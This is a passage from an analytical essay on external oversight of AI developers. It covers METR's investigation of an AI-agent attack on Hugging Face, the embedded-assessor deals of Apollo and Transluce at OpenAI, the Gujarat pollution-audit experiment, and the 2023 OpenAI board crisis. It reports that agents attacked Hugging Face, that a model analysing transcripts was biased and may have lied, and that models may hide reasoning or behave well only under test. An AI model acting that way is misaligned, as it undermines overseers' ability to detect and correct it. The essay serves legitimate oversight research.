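Within those limits, OpenAI was fairly generous. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice after METR pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators started with about 285 transcripts of agents' work and ended with about 1,300, all with the raw chain of thought. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model, but OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using it.

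Three people could not read all this in six days, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR found that the model's analysis was often biased toward the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that the model had lied. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. In an investigation this large, a monitor may end up relying on the models it is supposed to check.

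METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions. But METR also admits it worried that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its findings, but a monitor that depends on companies for future invitations has a reason to soften its criticism.

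### Altman's pledge and the November agreements

On 12 September, after Anthropic had made a similar promise, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that the company had published four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for them to follow. One principle would give OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor published them.

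Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, had been arguing for deeper access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before release, and that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. This seems right, especially as OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible. But Apollo was also wary of the September promises. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

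On 16 November the company announced its first four embedded assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apart from Apollo, they are:

- **METR**, which will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards for good results). It can set its own priorities within that run. METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring software in October, and the two organisations have provisionally agreed on another test of it.
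- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, which will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, which will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Transluce has published its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they ask for. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, although OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and desks.

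Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. This is the worst of the terms, because an internal-only model led the attack on Hugging Face, and Transluce could not warn the public if it found that another was dangerous. But the full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can complain directly to that committee, so managers cannot keep bad news from the people who are supposed to oversee them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

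Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of all four choices and is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily. He also thinks it clearly falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the pledge, which he takes as a sign that the company is backing away from the pledge. He hopes he is wrong and that the pilot leads to something better.

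### Apollo's terms, step by step

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives their subject as subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods people use to align and control it or its successors. They will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
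2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect that reasoning.

Apollo Research had published nearly the same list on 1 October, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), as claims that any developer should be able to make with confidence. So in this case the monitor chose the claims to be tested, which is better than assessing whatever argument the company chose to submit. The third claim will be the hardest to establish. One clear example would disprove it, but finding none in the records would be weak evidence unless the fourth claim were also true, because a model that could hide its reasoning might leave no sign of it there.

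For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected public and unreleased models, along with checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. Apollo will also get relevant training data, test results, records of changes to training, and the behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring software has flagged. It can talk to researchers who can explain this material, and it will have the computing power to run its own tests. But its access is limited to what has been judged "selected" or "relevant", whereas an employee who becomes suspicious can usually look further.

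Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detectability. Both will list the questions Apollo could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. The written terms are better than those of the Hugging Face investigation, which let OpenAI remove anything non-public. But almost everything interesting inside an AI company is confidential, so OpenAI will rarely need another reason to request a redaction.

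Apollo has also agreed not to publish anything it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

This rule has some merit, because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong and a company will find it harder to disown a statement it has formally confirmed. But OpenAI is likely to be most reluctant to confirm the statements the public most needs. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning nobody wrote down, and OpenAI wouldn't confirm it, Apollo could publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Readers would have to guess how serious it was.

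### The objections and OpenAI's defence

Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. The most specific public criticism comes from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Even Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

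Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". She was also surprised that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and asked readers to imagine being an employee without that access.

The approval rule would be less of a problem if staff felt safe raising concerns in other ways. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, doubts that staff feel safe. Koch wrote in October that OpenAI's latest firings showed the dangers of letting AI companies police themselves. An employee who had followed that news might reasonably avoid a conversation that the company had to know about.

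OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships over time.

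Some of this is fair, because the pilots are new, and if OpenAI gives the assessors more access in 2027, the 2026 limits will look like sensible caution. The point about standards is weaker, because a group of evaluators had published minimum conditions two months earlier.

### The Forum's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of twelve research organisations that want outside evaluation to be more rigorous and credible. Its open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt. They set five conditions:

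1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant commercial business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. **A range of views.** Each company embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
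3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can describe their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Companies may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in things like intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** A company cannot punish evaluators for an unflattering result through lawsuits, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue.
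5. **Access.** Evaluators get what the company's own highly privileged employees get for similar work, including one-to-one conversations with staff, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

OpenAI's agreements clearly fail the condition on access. They do better on transparency, since Apollo and Transluce can both describe their terms and Transluce can go directly to the board committee. But Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models has no stated time limit and applies whether or not a particular result would harm anyone. OpenAI has embedded several organisations, as the signatories wanted, but their work so far covers only alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and none of them is there to examine other risks such as biological weapons.

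The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, for the terms on which evaluators work. It includes a checklist that evaluators fill in and publish. METR used AEF-1 for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI.

### Goodfire at OpenAI and Accenture at Anthropic

Goodfire is a difficult case for the Forum's rules. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now examining OpenAI's training runs. Goodfire might be too hard on OpenAI to please its investor, or too soft to stay on good terms with a potential buyer. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but it still has a lot to gain from a good relationship with OpenAI.

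Anthropic's minority investment in Goodfire is not ownership in the ordinary sense, and the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over the company. The signatories did not say how large a stake would be too large. Goodfire's role is a bigger problem than its shareholders. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, who will use the findings to make models safer, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful, but an organisation that helps to fix the training process should not also be the one assuring the public that the process is safe.

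Anthropic has a similar problem with Accenture, a consulting company that is both its evaluator and its business partner. This seems to conflict directly with the Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one partner, whereas a small non-profit might not survive losing its access. But Accenture would still have a commercial reason to avoid a finding that put customers off Claude. Disclosing the partnership would help readers discount the result, but it would not remove the incentive. An evaluator like METR, which takes no money from AI companies, is in a better position in this respect, even though it depends on them for access.

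### The gaps in AEF-1

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) thinks the Forum's members would struggle to meet its first condition. He traced their connections and repeatedly found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. For example, one METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce, so two of OpenAI's four assessors are less separate than they look. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell also paid for the environmental inspectors.

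The comparison is effective, but connections like these do not show that any particular finding was wrong. Bak-Coleman replies that independence depends partly on whether a reasonable outsider would trust the evaluator. METR uses much the same test in its conflict-of-interest policy.

After that post, people involved with the Forum contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. He was unimpressed. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on 3 December, lists five gaps in the standard:

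- **Past and future jobs.** Evaluators must disclose whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. The question does not cover someone who has just left, has recently done consulting work or is about to accept a job offer.
- **Control by competitors.** The developer under evaluation must not control the evaluator, but there is no express ban on control by its rival. Evaluators do have to disclose a rival's shareholding.
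- **Family, friends and colleagues.** He thinks the standard is too lenient about personal relationships.
- **Future access.** AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from influencing today's report through the prospect of tomorrow's invitation.
- **Donors.** The people who fund an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The gap about jobs is the best documented. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic's research in November was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist correctly recorded that nobody on the team was working there. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures page, so METR seems to have disclosed more here than the checklist question required. He also found a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist omits that researcher's recent job at OpenAI.

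Other fields addressed this long ago. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. When American heart specialists write medical guidelines, anyone with ties to a company whose product competes with the one being considered can join the discussion but cannot vote. Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1 for not engaging with this experience in its 19 pages. A question about the past four years and any current job talks would take only a few lines and seems worth adding.

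The signatories' condition on independence covers ownership by any frontier company, so it is already stricter than the AEF-1 clause on control. Closing that gap would mostly mean changing the standard to match the letter. Future access is a much harder problem, because the developer decides which assessors to invite back, and no disclosure form can change that. The signatories do ask for protection from retaliation, but if a developer quietly failed to renew an agreement, it would be difficult to prove that this was retaliation.

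### Producing evidence instead of checking claims

Even an independent evaluator needs something definite to check. Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, thinks companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to check, and that no company has made public claims covering all the important questions. She would rather have outsiders work like scientists, by forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for creative ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can.

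Cotra gives three reasons for publishing. Companies find it legally and socially awkward to share details privately with competitors, so they mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, which rarely give enough detail to copy those methods. Publishing also lets scientists outside the companies weigh in. They would suffer in a catastrophe but would not profit from faster progress as company employees do, so she expects them to push for a different balance between speed and safety. Finally, publishing lets everyone judge an evaluator's work, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. In the long run, she wants the evidence to support shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally.

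Apollo instead designed its assessment to verify or falsify developers' claims. Its four claims are more precise than most, but Cotra's objection still partly applies. Whether "strong" tests would bring out subversion depends on how strong the tests are, and there is no agreed way to measure that. The disagreement will matter less if Apollo can publish the data behind its answers. If OpenAI redacts that data, readers will have only Apollo's verdict on the four claims.

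Cotra offers the Hugging Face report as an example of what she wants, and thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can. That seems a little optimistic, because METR did not publish its prompts or code, though it explained its methods at length, and an AI model did much of the reading. Still, a reader can learn far more from that report than from the heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November.

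The main objection to publishing more is that rivals would use the evidence to build stronger models faster, which was Anthropic's reason for those redactions. Cotra's argument depends on competitors learning from what evaluators publish, but they would learn about more than safety. Developers differ, though, in what they withhold. In late November, OpenAI published figures showing how well successive models had predicted unseen text, a basic measure of progress in training, and Mowshowitz called this an excellent sign.

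## Who chooses and pays the auditor: the Gujarat pollution experiment

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the outsiders who would assess them. Nobody has run an experiment on AI companies to test whether that choice changes what monitors report, but four economists ran one on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). They took the choice of auditor away from about half the plants in the trial and left it with the others. Auditors told the truth far more often under the new system, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution.

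### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants that were likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the group the economists studied hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the plant's air and water pollution, and send the results to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

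The rules looked strict. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could decertify an auditor for filing false reports. A plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

But a plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and the average price was about 24,000. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The Board thought the reports were useless and hardly reviewed them. Industry then went to court to end the audits, arguing that the Board did not follow them up, but lost the case.

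### How the trial worked

The trial covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them into a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. The researchers changed four things for the first group:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
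- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. This covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

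Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants in the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups.

### What the auditors reported and what the plants did

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), with 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59 per cent were over the limit and 19 per cent were in the band. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. An auditor who was only protecting a client would have had no reason to make a clean plant look worse, so many auditors were probably writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

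Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but didn't end false reporting. Its auditors still put 39 per cent of plants in the band just below the particulate limit, where the colleges found only 14 per cent.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. They reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. So the new system did not work just by attracting more honest firms.

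Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The fall was mostly in water pollution and almost entirely at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because an honest audit gave a plant a strong reason to clean up only if the Board was likely to punish it. The Board threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by more than ten times, but in fewer than 10 per cent when it was less than one and a half times over.

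The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports, because a few very dirty plants under the old system had a large effect on it. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were real, since those plants had histories of violations. They also tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, although the cost figure leaves out some of what plants spent on cutting pollution.

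### Four changes at once

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. Nobody can say how much random assignment, the central pool, the repeat measurements and the bonus each contributed to the effect.

There is some evidence that the bonus mattered. Reported pollution in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, and did not jump in the old system. But the change applied to every plant in the new system at the same time, so something else that happened then could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that the repeat visits mattered. After the colleges rechecked one of an audit firm's plants in the old system, the firm's reports on plants in that system became more accurate.

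Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the money without doing the work. Repeat measurements do little if plants can still seek out lenient auditors, and so does random assignment if the fee is too low to pay for the work. This argument is plausible, but the trial doesn't prove it.

This question became practical when Gujarat adopted only part of the package. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the Board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012. The High Court's approval took until 2015, when the Board introduced random assignment and fixed fees. As of 2019 it had not started on-site rechecks. J-PAL reports that software now picks the auditors, so neither officials nor plants can choose them,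 and that plants pay a fixed price. Gujarat had therefore adopted an untested version that lacked rechecks, the part best able to catch a lying auditor. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh looked at the reform but continued to let plants certify themselves.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules for environmental audits. The rules require auditors to be assigned at random, but they leave fees to later guidelines and do not require anyone to routinely repeat the auditors' measurements. Some clauses still mention audits that a company assigns to an auditor, so it is unclear how much choice companies will keep.

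### When a monitor will report bad news

Economic theory helps to explain why Gujarat's auditors lied and what might stop others from doing so. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an owner who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. If the owner can see every payment, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed salary, and the supervisor has no reason to lie.

Hidden rewards spoil this solution. Suppose a worker makes parts, a production engineer checks a sample for faults, and the owner sees only that the parts have arrived. The owner wants to pay the worker less when the engineer finds many faults. The worker then gains from a false report and can share the gain with the engineer. In this extreme case the engineer is useless, because the two will always agree on the report that pays best. The engineer becomes useful again if the owner can observe something else related to quality.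 In Gujarat, the repeat measurements provided that information.

Tirole expects most hidden rewards to be something other than money. For a monitor, the obvious one is being invited back. Tirole also thinks long relationships help people collude, which may be why governments move civil servants between posts.

This gives a simple condition for honest reporting. Suppose a monitor has found something bad. Let V be the value to the monitor of future work or access, and p the chance that publishing the finding ends it. Let b be whatever the monitor gains directly from honesty, such as a bonus or a clear conscience. Let q be the chance that someone catches the monitor hiding the finding, and L what the monitor would then lose.

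A monitor that publishes can expect b + (1 − p)V. One that hides the finding can expect V − qL. Publishing is better when

b + qL > pV.

The left side is what a monitor gains or keeps by being honest, and the right side is what it loses. The invented figures below show how three monitors might fare, with b set to zero to simplify the arithmetic.

| Set-up | What honesty protects (q × L) | What honesty costs (p × V) | Best choice for the monitor |
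|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by the developer | 5% × $4 million = $200,000 | 50% × $2 million = $1 million | Hide the finding |
| Paid from a pool, with rechecks | 20% × $4 million = $800,000 | 2% × $2 million = $40,000 | Report it |
| Unpaid, but dependent on access | 5% × $10 million = $500,000 | 30% × $3 million = $900,000 | Hide the finding |

For an auditor paid by the developer, honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of being caught lying were at least 25 per cent. Under the pool, the developer has almost no influence over the auditor's next job, so a 5 per cent chance would be enough.

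The unpaid evaluator has more to lose from a scandal, because its reputation is almost all it has. It still hides the finding, because it can't work without access. Paying it from a pool would not help, since it has no fee to lose. But if a law protected its access and cut the chance of losing it to 5 per cent, reporting the finding would cost the evaluator only $150,000, and it would report.

Real monitors are more honest than the table suggests, because b is not zero. Many people work at AI evaluators because they are worried about AI, and they would hate to hide a dangerous result. METR's criticisms of Anthropic suggest that this reluctance has some effect. The condition is still useful for seeing what a developer can influence, mostly p and V.

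### What happens when the developer has more to lose

So far the developer has only been able to end the relationship. It can also offer something extra for silence, and it can afford to offer more when a bad finding would cost it more. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, apply this idea to an agency that regulates a monopoly and reports to Congress. The agency can hide what it learns about the company's costs. If the company's stake in the agency's silence is S, and it costs the company 1 + λ dollars to give the agency a dollar's worth of benefit, the most it can offer is S/(1 + λ). For a monitor to be honest whatever the developer offers, the condition becomes

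b + qL > pV + S/(1 + λ).

The extra cost λ comes from things like ethics laws and the risk of exposure. Besides bribes, the benefits can include future jobs, personal relationships, and a company's choice not to criticise the agency in public, all of which Laffont and Tirole mention.

Suppose it costs the developer $4 to give the auditor $1 worth of hidden benefit. The pool auditor in the table has $760,000 more to lose than to gain from lying, so a developer with more than about $3 million at stake could tempt it to lie. A developer with $100 million at stake, a modest amount for an AI company whose next model might earn billions, could offer up to $25 million worth of benefit. Even if rechecks caught every lie, the auditor would lose only $4 million, so the rechecks would not be enough to deter it.

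A developer with more at stake is also more likely to punish a monitor by withdrawing work or access, so p rises. A company has little reason to punish an evaluator over a finding about a minor model, but it might do so over one that would delay its main product by six months.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress lets the company keep less of the profit from low costs, so the company gains less by hiding how low its costs are. An AI regulator could do something similar by basing a release decision on several monitors' findings, so that no single finding mattered much to the developer. But Gujarat's dirtiest plants probably cleaned up because a bad audit could get their power cut off. If a bad finding has little effect on a developer, the developer has little reason either to corrupt the auditor or to fix the problem. A regulator would probably do better to keep the consequences serious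 and spend more on catching false reports.

### Accounting after Enron

After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards, inspects audit firms and can enforce its rules. It required every listed company to have an audit committee of directors independent of management. According to the Center for Audit Quality (2021), an industry body, this committee now appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor, which management might once have done. The act also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit.

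In the honest-reporting condition, inspections raise q, the chance of being caught. The limits on other services lower V because the auditor has less business to lose. The audit committee should lower p because the managers who prepared the accounts no longer decide whether to keep the auditor.

But the auditor still depends on the company for its fee. Directors who are independent of the chief executive may still dislike news that lowers the share price. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but that the requirement was not adopted. According to EY (2017), itself a large audit firm, fees from public companies and broker-dealers pay for the new system of oversight. American accounting therefore has a pool of money to pay the people who inspect auditors,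 but not the auditors themselves. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor.

### How far this carries over to AI

Brundage and colleagues want to copy much of this. They propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting regulator, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard terms, so that developers cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

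Randomly assigning auditors to AI developers would be difficult, because it requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more of them wanted to work in the new system than it could use. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model for misalignment, and they can't substitute for those that specialise in biological weapons. Some also have ties to particular developers. If only three auditors were eligible, a developer would expect to be assigned the same one again soon, and both would have a reason to stay on good terms.

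Frequent changes of auditor would also waste a lot of effort, since an evaluator can spend weeks learning how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better in complex settings such as financial auditing. This conflicts with Tirole's warning about long relationships. As a reasonable compromise, someone other than the developer could assign an evaluator for a fixed term of perhaps two or three years, which the developer could not shorten or extend.

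Repeat measurement may be harder to copy in AI audits than the assignment of auditors. The colleges could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. Two honest teams testing an AI model for deception may disagree because they wrote different tests, and nobody can yet say which is right. A bonus for matching the second team would encourage the first to use the most conventional tests and leave out strange results, which may be the ones that matter most. Unannounced visits would also help less. They can catch a plant that turns on its filters only for the auditor, but a model that recognises tests may behave well whenever anyone tests it.

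Some parts of an AI audit are easier to recheck. A second team could rerun a sample of the reported tests on the same version of the model, or read a random selection of the transcripts the first team classified. It could also check that the first team had seen the documents it relied on. These checks would catch invented or careless work, which was most of the problem in Gujarat, but they would not catch a badly chosen question.

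The biggest difference is access. Gujarat's plants had to take the auditor they were given and could lose their electricity if they filed no report. Even so, roughly three in ten plants in the trial filed no audit in a given year. An AI company that turns down an embedded evaluator faces no such penalty, and one that accepts has a large say in the terms.

Reforms that deal only with money therefore miss much of the problem. METR already takes nothing from developers except free use of their models, and AEF-1's rules on disclosing funding can't guarantee that a developer will invite an evaluator back. Paying auditors from a central pool would do more for commercial auditors, whose fees come from the companies they check. An evaluator like METR would benefit more from a legal right of access that continues after an unfavorable report and is enforced by someone the developer cannot dismiss.

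## OpenAI's non-profit board: legal authority without leverage

Unlike METR and the Gujarat auditors, who could only report what they found, OpenAI's board of directors could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Wednesday he had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board.

### Control on paper in 2023

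OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. The research needed far more money than donors were giving, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take money from investors. OpenAI capped investors' profits and warned them that they might never see a return. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

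The directors' duty was to the mission, and they could put it ahead of the investors' interests. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a non-profit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". These beneficiaries can't vote the directors out. Only the attorney general and the courts had the legal power to overrule the board.

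Three directors had left earlier in 2023 and the board had not replaced them. Six remained, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so the other four could form a majority. Those four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

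### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board was dismissing him. The public statement, reported by O'Brien (2023), said that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before everyone else. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the company the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cited a report that three more people had left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

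On Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to financial, safety or security issues. Investors pressed the board to reverse the dismissal. The directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, but the talks did not lead to one.

On Sunday, Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. By then Murati was pushing for his return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article in the education company DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. The talks failed, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shortly before midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

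On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter telling the board to reinstate Altman and Brockman and resign. Otherwise, they wrote, they might join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs for all of them. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

By Tuesday 21 November, the board was also losing its second interim chief executive, Shear, who had threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. Late that evening, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. In return, the old directors kept Altman and Brockman off the board at first and got Altman to accept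 an investigation.

### Why legal power was not enough

The board controlled a company whose value was mostly in its staff, and it could not make them stay. It could have kept the name, offices and models, but could not have done much with them without engineers. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology. Nadella said in an interview that week that Microsoft had the people, computing power and rights to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

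It is ordinarily hard for 700 people to resign together, because each risks being the only one who leaves. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk. Altman's dismissal had also put in doubt a planned sale in which investors led by Thrive Capital would buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees therefore had a reason to sign whether they believed in Altman or only wanted to sell their shares.

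The letter may have been partly a bluff. Signing a letter is easier than changing jobs, and many of the signatories might have disliked working for a company as large as Microsoft. But the board could find out only by letting the deadline pass, and if the threat was real, most of the staff would have gone to a company with no duty to the mission. According to the letter, the directors told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That is a defensible reading of a non-profit's duties, but it was a terrible thing to tell people whose savings were in the company.

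The directors made their position worse by asking investors, staff and two interim chief executives to trust them while sharing almost none of their evidence. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a 52-page memo about Altman that he had prepared for the independent directors, much of it based on material from Murati. If the board had shown Shear a version of it on his first day, he might have defended the decision instead of threatening to quit. Even so, Murati worked to bring Altman back, so she seems to have feared the company's collapse more than his return.

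Even a good explanation might not have been enough, because the board also had no ally to pay the staff, provide computing power and reassure customers through a fight lasting perhaps several months. Microsoft could have done this, but it wanted Altman reinstated or, failing that, to hire him. Anthropic was a rival with its own expenses. The attorneys general could have defended the board's legal authority, but they could not have provided engineers or chips.

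### Two readings of the reversal

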